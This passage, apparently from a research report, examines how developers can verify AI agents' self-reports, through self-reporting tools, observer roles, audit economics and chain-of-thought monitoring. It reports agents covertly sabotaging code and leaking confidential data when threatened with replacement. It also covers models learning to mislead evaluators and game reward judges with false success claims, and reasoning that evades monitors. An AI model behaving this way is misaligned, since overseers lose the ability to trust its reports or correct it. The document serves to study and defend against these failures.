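All these methods rely on someone asking the agent a question. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to report their own misbehaviour while working. They gave each agent a tool called report_scheming and tried to make it call the tool automatically whenever it misbehaved covertly. They chose this single, concrete habit because they expected it to be easier to instil than different goals or general honesty.

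To make the training data, the researchers ran agents in 45 artificial environments and instructed them to pursue a hidden side task while completing a user's main task. A labeller that knew the full instructions marked every action that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the tool beside each one. Filtering left about 400 contrasting pairs of runs for each model.

They tested the result in 15 other environments, including some where the agent had to plant a hidden flaw in code. Their main measure was the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the hidden task undetected.

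| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

On harmless runs, the agents almost never called the tool. When they did call it, a verifier had good reason to believe them.

The training also makes the absence of a report evidence that the agent behaved well. If GPT-4.1 succeeded as often after training as before, its reports exposed about 89% of its successful attacks. If an agent with that reporting rate secretly misbehaved in 5% of its jobs, a job without a report would have only about a 0.6% chance of hidden misbehaviour. If the agent reported just 30% of its misbehaviour, the chance would be about 3.6%, not far below the original 5%. The log of a job without a report looks the same in both cases, so the developer needs a current estimate of how often the agent reports its own misbehaviour.

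That estimate will not always hold, because pressure can suppress the reports and no single defence that Lee and colleagues tried was fully robust.

Combining self-reports with a second model that monitored the agent's outputs gave the best protection. The two methods caught different attacks. A GPT-4.1 monitor, with its threshold set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. Self-reports worked best when each action looked normal by itself, as with a hidden flaw in otherwise sensible code. The monitor did as well or better when a single command revealed the attack.

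The agents in these tests were told to misbehave, but a developer would worry more about an agent that decides to do so on its own. Lee and colleagues put agents in charge of a company's email, where the agents discovered that an executive wanted to replace them. They had a general goal but were not told to harm anyone. In one run, an agent sent confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. Undetected harm fell as the number of training pairs grew from 42 to 131 to 395, which suggests that the habit of reporting was not just a response to the wording of the original instructions.

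The alarm depends on the agent recognising that what it is doing is covert misbehaviour. An agent might see nothing to report if it special-cases a test input because it thinks the test is badly written, or if it overstates how much it has checked. The three models were also well behind the frontier when the results appeared, and a more capable agent could be better at recognising its misconduct, concealing it, or both.

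### An observer inside the agent's own model

Developers train agents to be helpful and to complete tasks, which gives an agent many incentives to describe itself flatteringly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to remove these incentives by adding a third role, the "observer", alongside the user and assistant. The observer uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the assistant and processes the same conversation. It answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy. The assistant never sees the questions or the answers.

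The researchers started with Qwen3.6-27B, a model of moderate size, and trained the observer in two stages.

1. They gave it about 50,000 examples of two kinds. In one, the observer read a user's request and predicted something about the coming reply, such as how it would begin. The researchers got the answers by sampling five replies. In the other, they secretly gave the assistant a trait, such as the manner of a disappointed museum guide, and the observer answered questions about the resulting reply without seeing the instruction.
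2. They used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. Some questions asked how a specific change to the prompt would alter the assistant's behaviour. The researchers made the change, sampled new replies, and rewarded the observer according to how close its estimate came to the true rate.

Some of the secret traits involved deliberate dishonesty, so the observer had already practised judging whether replies were truthful. The tests covered lying, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and bias in situations unlike those in the observer's training. The table gives the average AUROC for answers without reasoning.

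| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model, GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models, given the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

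The observer's clearest advantage over outside monitors came on questions that could not be answered from the transcript. In one test, a user describes a dispute, gives an opinion and asks who was in the wrong. The observer must judge whether the assistant would have reached a different verdict without the user's opinion. A one-word answer reveals almost nothing about this, but the observer has access to the computation that produced it.

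The outside models' poor scores are weaker evidence of privileged access than they appear. The researchers rely on them because those models had the same training as the observer but different weights. Yet both outside models did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training. One scored close to chance at spotting replies in which the assistant falsely claimed to be human or to have run code, while GLM-5.3 detected these almost perfectly from the text. Lack of access to the assistant's weights can't explain that gap, and the outside models seem to have failed to apply their training to the new questions. The observer's lead of 0.079 over GLM-5.3 is a more sensible measure of its advantage, although it mixes the effects of training and access.

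Adding a prompt that called for honest answers also brought honesty training closer to the observer, raising its score from 0.864 to 0.884. It then matched or beat the observer on three of the five tests. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from a test that involved predicting how an irrelevant bet would shift the assistant's numerical estimates, and the observer had practised predicting the assistant's behaviour.

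The evaluation closest to the developer's problem used coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The observer saw an action the assistant proposed and judged whether someone should stop it. Its AUROC was 0.985, but on only 40 examples, 20 of them cheating. Giving just one cheating example the lowest score would have reduced the AUROC by about 0.05. The evaluation of lies under pressure had 146 examples, and the observer did slightly worse on it than the best alternative.

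The observer also did worse with reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 but well below its score without reasoning. The researchers suspect this is because they could read a fine-grained probability directly from the model when it didn't reason, whereas with reasoning the observer had to write down a rounder number. Even if they are right, a weak verifier will usually want reasons to examine, and the version with the best score gives none. The researchers did not measure whether the observer's longer written answers were accurate.

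Training the observer also made the assistant more reliable under direct questioning, raising its score from 0.776 to 0.892. But the two share weights, so if training gave the assistant a reason to deceive, the observer might acquire it too. The researchers did not test models with hidden objectives from further training. They advise against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

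An observer of this kind suits scalable oversight because its ability grows with the agent's. For the same reason, the developer can't check most of its answers and has to decide how far to trust them based on its record on questions the developer can check.

### From answers that can be checked to answers that cannot

Researchers have scored these methods only on questions whose answers they could check, but developers want self-reports mainly for questions where they can't. To trust those reports, developers have to infer that a model that has learned to answer truthfully when someone can check will also do so when nobody can.

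There is some evidence that efforts to improve models' reports about themselves can carry over to new settings. Wang and colleagues gave their methods no labelled examples from the five test settings, since a real overseer wouldn't know the answers, and honesty still rose. In experiments by Li and colleagues, two-message exchanges about school subjects changed how a model answered after tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a new source of prompts and to a different kind of test. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results, though a developer who doesn't know what to ask needs an explanation more than a prediction.

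Other attempts generalized poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies by open-source models. The detectors barely beat models that were only prompted on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for training models to explain themselves honestly that gained 35 percentage points in the narrow setting where researchers usually test such methods, but only 2 points on more general questions.

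Even the test results may be misleading, because the models tested may not be lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, borrows an example from earlier work: a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. The paper found that many models trained to lie for research don't still believe the truth, so both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors are hard to interpret. A method that seems to make such a model honest may only have restored an old belief.

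How much we must extrapolate from checked reports to unchecked ones depends on why the others went unchecked. Often checking is possible but takes too much work to do every time, as with an agent's claim that it never touched the tests during a long session. The developer can then pick some reports at random and search the full logs for those sessions. If 1% of the reports were false, an audit of 299 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The result also applies to the unaudited reports, as long as the agent could not tell in advance which ones the developer would choose. The developer would need to repeat the audit for a new model or a new kind of task.

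Random audits do not help when no amount of effort would reveal the answer. Suppose the developer asks whether the agent worked out its fix or remembered a published one from its training data. The log looks the same in both cases, and evidence about whether models can observe their own processing is mixed, so even an honest agent might not know. Researchers could test such reports by training a model on the fixes for some faults but not others, then comparing its reports on the two groups. A model that could not tell the groups apart would give the developer no reason to believe its answer. Success would be some evidence that its answer can be trusted, provided that it remembers deliberately planted fixes in the same way as those in its ordinary training data.

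## What happens when the agent gains by convincing the verifier?

A developer can use random audits to estimate how often an agent's reports have been false, but that rate may change when the agent is rewarded for having its reports accepted. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, in which an informed party wants a less informed one to make a particular decision. They distinguish statements that anyone could make from evidence that nobody can forge.

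### Cheap talk and hard evidence

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analysed "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. How much such messages convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

Suppose the quality of a code change is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer wants their trust in the change to match its quality, while the agent always wants that trust to be 0.1 higher. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the developer's trust and the level that party prefers. The agent can then credibly convey at most whether the quality is above or below 0.3, because on a finer scale it would gain by exaggerating. If the agent wants trust to be at least 0.25 higher than the quality, its messages convey nothing and the developer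 should ignore them.

An agent that gains from acceptance regardless of what it did is in that last position when it reports "I did not cheat". Real agents' reports are more informative than the theory predicts for such an agent. About four-fifths of the claims in the FaithDetector test were faithful, presumably because training also rewards things other than acceptance.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied evidence that the informed party can withhold but not forge. Suppose an agent runs ten tests and shows the developer seven passes. The developer knows that the agent ran ten and could just as easily have shown every result.

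An agent with ten passes would show all ten, so a developer who sees only nine can conclude that the other test failed. An agent with nine passes therefore has a reason to show all nine, since showing eight would look like two failures. The same reasoning applies at every lower number, so a developer who sees seven passes should conclude that the other three tests failed, and the agent gains nothing by hiding them. Economists call this argument unravelling.

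It works only if the developer is sceptical enough. A developer who assumed that the missing tests had passed at a typical rate of 80% would credit the agent with 9.4 passes. A developer who followed SmartSnap's rule that unshown events did not happen would be suitably sceptical about a missing pass but far too generous about a missing failure. The developer should instead assume whatever would be worst for the agent's claim.

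### When the verifier does not know what is missing

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can fail when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are good, and the agent has time to run the full test suite on 60% of the good changes and 60% of the bad ones. The test results are always correct. The agent discloses a pass but withholds a failure.

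Out of 1,000 changes, the agent tests 600 and reports only the 420 that pass. The developer can't tell the 180 failures from the 400 untested changes, 280 of which are good. About 48% of these 580 changes without a result are good, so an agent that hides a failed test and claims it ran out of time can make a bad change look 48% likely to be good. The developer also underrates untested changes from honest agents, which are 70% likely to be good.

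If the agent tested 95% of its changes, only about 10% of those without a reported result would be good, so a missing result would count against a change nearly as much as an admitted failure. A developer who requires 90% confidence would reject the changes without a reported result in both cases. The danger is greatest when the developer's standard is low enough that these changes meet it.

A log outside the agent's control can show which tests the agent ran, and this restores the conditions for unravelling. But an agent that expects a test to fail could skip it and truthfully report that it has no result, so the developer also needs to specify the required tests in advance and treat a skipped one as a failure.

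Competition between informed parties can also solve the problem. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a decision-maker may not need to know what evidence exists if rival parties have it and at least one of them always gains by revealing what the other hides. Suppose a critic reads the agent's log and exposes 90% of the 180 hidden failures. Only 18 then remain among the changes with no result, and the share of good changes in that group rises from 48% to 67%. This protects the developer and restores most of the confidence that honest agents had lost.

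The critic must have access to the same records and an incentive to use them. If training rewards it for agreeing with the agent, or if it tends to miss the same problems as the agent, the failures may stay hidden.

### How much auditing deters a lie?

Suppose a false claim of success earns the agent 1 if it passes and costs 4 if an audit exposes it, while an honest admission of failure earns 0. Let p be the share of claims the developer audits, and d the chance that an audit of a false claim detects the lie. The expected value of lying is

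(1 − pd) × 1 − pd × 4 = 1 − 5pd

The agent loses on average by lying once pd exceeds 1/5. If audits catch 80% of lies, auditing more than 25% of claims is enough to deter lying. If audits catch only 15%, the agent still gains 0.25 on average by lying, even when the developer audits every claim. The catch rate may be close to 80% when the developer reruns a test to check that a change fixes a fault, and close to 15% when the developer looks for signs that the agent copied a solution.

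A larger penalty can make up for a weak audit, but it also falls on honest agents that the audit wrongly accuses. Suppose the developer audits every claim and raises the penalty to 9. With a detection rate of 15%, a lie is worth 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. If the audit also flags 12% of true claims, a true claim of success is worth 1 − 10 × 0.12 = −0.2. The agent then does better by reporting failure even when it has succeeded.

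Even when audits deter lies, an agent can gain from overconfident claims. Most of the false reports in coding sessions overstated real work, and an agent often doesn't know whether its change is correct. If it believes a claim is true with probability t, and audits never flag true claims, claiming success is worth 1 − (1 − t) × 5pd on average. With the original penalty of 4, a detection rate of 80% and audits of 30% of claims, a claim the agent knows to be false is worth −0.2, but the agent gains by claiming success whenever it is more than about 17% sure. Auditing every claim would raise that threshold to only 75%.

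Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses a related problem, in which an investor can learn a borrower's true profits only by paying for an inspection. If inspections cannot be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the investor inspects only when the borrower reports being unable to pay. The investor therefore inspects the reports that a dishonest borrower would gain by making. An agent that gains from acceptance would benefit from falsely claiming success, so the developer should spend most of the audit budget on checking claims of success.

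### Why a trained agent is not like a borrower

A borrower knows the contract and can work out the best thing to report, but a trained agent may not make that calculation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, so an audit policy affects the agent only through the reports it tried during training. After deployment, a penalty changes the agent's behaviour only if the developer uses the audit results in further training. An agent that can tell training from deployment might also be honest only in training.

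In the formula, d is fixed, but training can lower it. Suppose audits catch an agent's careless lies 80% of the time and its subtle ones 15% of the time, and the developer audits half of all claims. A careless lie is worth −1 to the agent and a subtle one about 0.63. If the agent tells both equally often, lying has an average value of about −0.19, so the policy seems sufficient. But training will tend to remove the careless lies and reinforce the subtle ones, and the overall detection rate will fall from 47.5% towards 15%.

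*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies where to use limited oversight when the agent can choose to ask for it. It models this as a cooperative problem, so its guarantees don't cover an agent that gains by avoiding a check.

### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes models more correct or only more convincing.

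They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, one reward model imitated judgments of arguments about such questions, and another imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

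They then drew 250 questions for each task and asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
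|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increases.

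The trained story models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests, and the original's failed the first one. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

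The cause of these results is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model often could not have known the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. The original researchers defend withholding the story from the reward model as a way to imitate evaluators who have no time to read a long text.

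When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in the general-preference experiment, accuracy rose with reward. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the model for the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. Their result makes it hard to use the original figures as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The original experiment still shows what can happen when the agent cannot find the right answer and the verifier cannot check it, because training can then only make the agent more persuasive.

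A stronger agent can often find the right answer. The corrected experiment suggests that training may then improve correctness, as long as the reward also depends on it. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded their models directly for being correct, correctness rose, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

### Assurances of success inside the evidence

An agent can also learn to put flattering statements where a verifier expects records. Yang and colleagues point to a case in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate software environments. Given an agent's action, such as a terminal command, the model predicts what the real system would return, so other agents can practise without a real system.

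A second language model judged each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and its scores became rewards. The simulator learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

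The case is worrying for curated evidence because the assurance appeared in what was supposed to be a tool's output. A verifier that distrusts an agent's final message may still trust a line that looks like a system message. If other agents had trained in this simulator, they could also have learned from successes that the real software would not have produced.

The researchers responded in three ways. For some examples, a program marked the prediction right or wrong, so wording could not influence the reward. They combined the judge's scores with this reward in a ratio of nine to one. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, so praise there earned nothing. Finally, they separated the prediction from the simulator's reasoning, so the judge never saw any praise the reasoning contained. These protections are sensible, but most of the reward still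 came from a language model's judgment, and exact matching is impossible where many outputs would be acceptable.

Boasting works better on some judges than others. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier assistant, SALMON, that learned to claim its answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. They also cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive reply, with no content about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. Attacks that exploited the structure of the judge's input did much better. Developers should therefore not assume that a judge that ignores obvious boasting will resist every other tactic an agent might learn.

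### Can a verifier rely on the agent's reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can help a verifier check an agent's claim that it did not cheat, because it may show that the agent knew it was taking a forbidden shortcut. But if training penalised such admissions, the agent might keep taking the shortcut and stop mentioning it. Its reasoning would then be closer to a bare assertion. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

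In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and warned that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well a monitor can judge a model's behavior. In the main tests, a model did a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done, such as whether it had tried to cheat. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought at most lengths, and generally harder when the monitor saw everything, but easier from its actions and outputs alone.

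Most of the decline came from shorter or empty chains of thought. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly disappeared. But in coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra was still harder to monitor at short lengths. It often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but whether or not it is deliberate, it makes the reasoning weaker evidence for a developer.

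The tests of control measured whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or avoiding certain words. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to satisfy a monitor.

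When the researchers instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstructed version of OpenAI's systems and hide the sabotage, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to its reasoning. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to everything, although it sometimes avoided triggering the production system's most urgent alert. The researchers found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Developers should therefore monitor an agent's actions and reasoning together.

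OpenAI is still investigating the cause of these results. They do not show that Astra learned to deceive its monitors because training punished honest reasoning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure of that kind. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and this control was correlated with the ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. A model that needs to write less leaves less for a monitor to read, even if training never rewarded it for hiding anything.

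Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same network layers repeatedly and can do more work without writing it down. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes do not explain the increase in control. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would take the technique further until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

When a model is harder to monitor, a lower count of flagged misbehaviour may partly reflect violations the monitor missed. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Missed violations could explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's violations as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, usually show up in an agent's actions.

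The share of tasks flagged for minor misbehaviour fell from 19.46% to 13.62%. Minor misbehaviour includes overclaiming success, which can be much harder to tell from an honest mistake without seeing the reasoning. A 30% drop in the monitor's detection rate would produce this decline even if Astra behaved no better.

### Rewarding the report separately from the task

An agent has less reason to exaggerate if its report cannot change its reward for the task. Yang and colleagues propose evaluations that score the task and the report separately. Overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports of the same work would get the same task score, but the accurate report would get a higher reporting score.

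In one case, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one of them, a button. An accurate report would keep the six correct items and mention the missing one, instead of withdrawing the whole claim. Honest-only output channels apply the same separation to a whole stream of text.

The reporting score could also discourage the agent from overstating its confidence. Suppose the agent states a probability r that its change is correct and earns 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the change is correct and 0 if not. An agent that is 60% confident expects to earn 0.76 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.60 if it claims certainty. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The developer can score only a random sample of reports, and honest reporting will still be the agent's best choice at any audit rate, as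 long as the report doesn't affect anything else the agent gains.

The audits still have to be accurate. If they miss 85% of faulty changes, a change that is 60% likely to be correct has a 94% chance of passing (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85). The agent would earn the best score by reporting 0.94, so training would teach it to predict the audit's verdict. Where audits rarely catch faults, improving the scoring formula does little good unless the audits also improve.

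During training, an opponent could improve the audit by pointing to evidence the judge would miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training with feedback from another AI model makes models less likely to earn reward without doing the intended task.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A detector such as FaithDetector could score far more reports than people can, but Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach the agent to evade it. The developer should therefore use other checks only for measurement, not for training. These checks should work differently from the ones used in training, because two detectors built on the same model and instructions may fail on the same reports.

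OpenAI's system card describes a similar precaution in tests of harmful requests. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data, so comparing the two halves would show whether the agent resisted only the attacker used in training.

A check can lose its independence even if the agent never trains on it. Suppose a reserved check wrongly approves a dishonest agent 10% of the time. If the developer discards each version that fails and tries another, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten dishonest versions will pass, assuming the results are independent. The developer should therefore limit how often a reserved check influences decisions and replace it from time to time.

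Reserved checks may also fail to measure the agent's ordinary behaviour if it recognises them. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Some checks should therefore use real work, where the agent has no special clue that anyone will examine the result.

Testing a check on planted misbehaviour is not enough either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The original version had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but their improved version did little better than chance on the model they had trained with simple tests. Success on the planted fault did not carry over to that model's errors, whatever their cause.

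### Measuring false acceptance as the agent improves

A developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Even a real improvement in the agent's work can hide that the verifier is catching a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an agent's share of faulty changes falls from 30% to 20%, while the verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as it did among the programmers. Out of 1,000 changes, the number of faulty ones accepted rises from about 89 to 96, even though the agent produces fewer of them.

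To notice this, the developer needs to know whether some of the changes are actually correct. One way to find out is to check a random sample of each version's work far more thoroughly than usual, including changes the ordinary verifier accepted. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty changes in the sample that the ordinary verifier accepted. The developer should also compare versions on tasks that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because a more capable agent's remaining mistakes may come from harder tasks.

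This measurement takes more work as the agent improves. A sample of 200 changes will contain about 60 faulty ones if 30% of changes are faulty, but only about four if 2% are, which is too few for a useful estimate. The developer would then need to check about 3,000 changes to find 60 faulty ones. The developer could find faults faster by concentrating the thorough checks on difficult tasks, but the result would apply only to those tasks.
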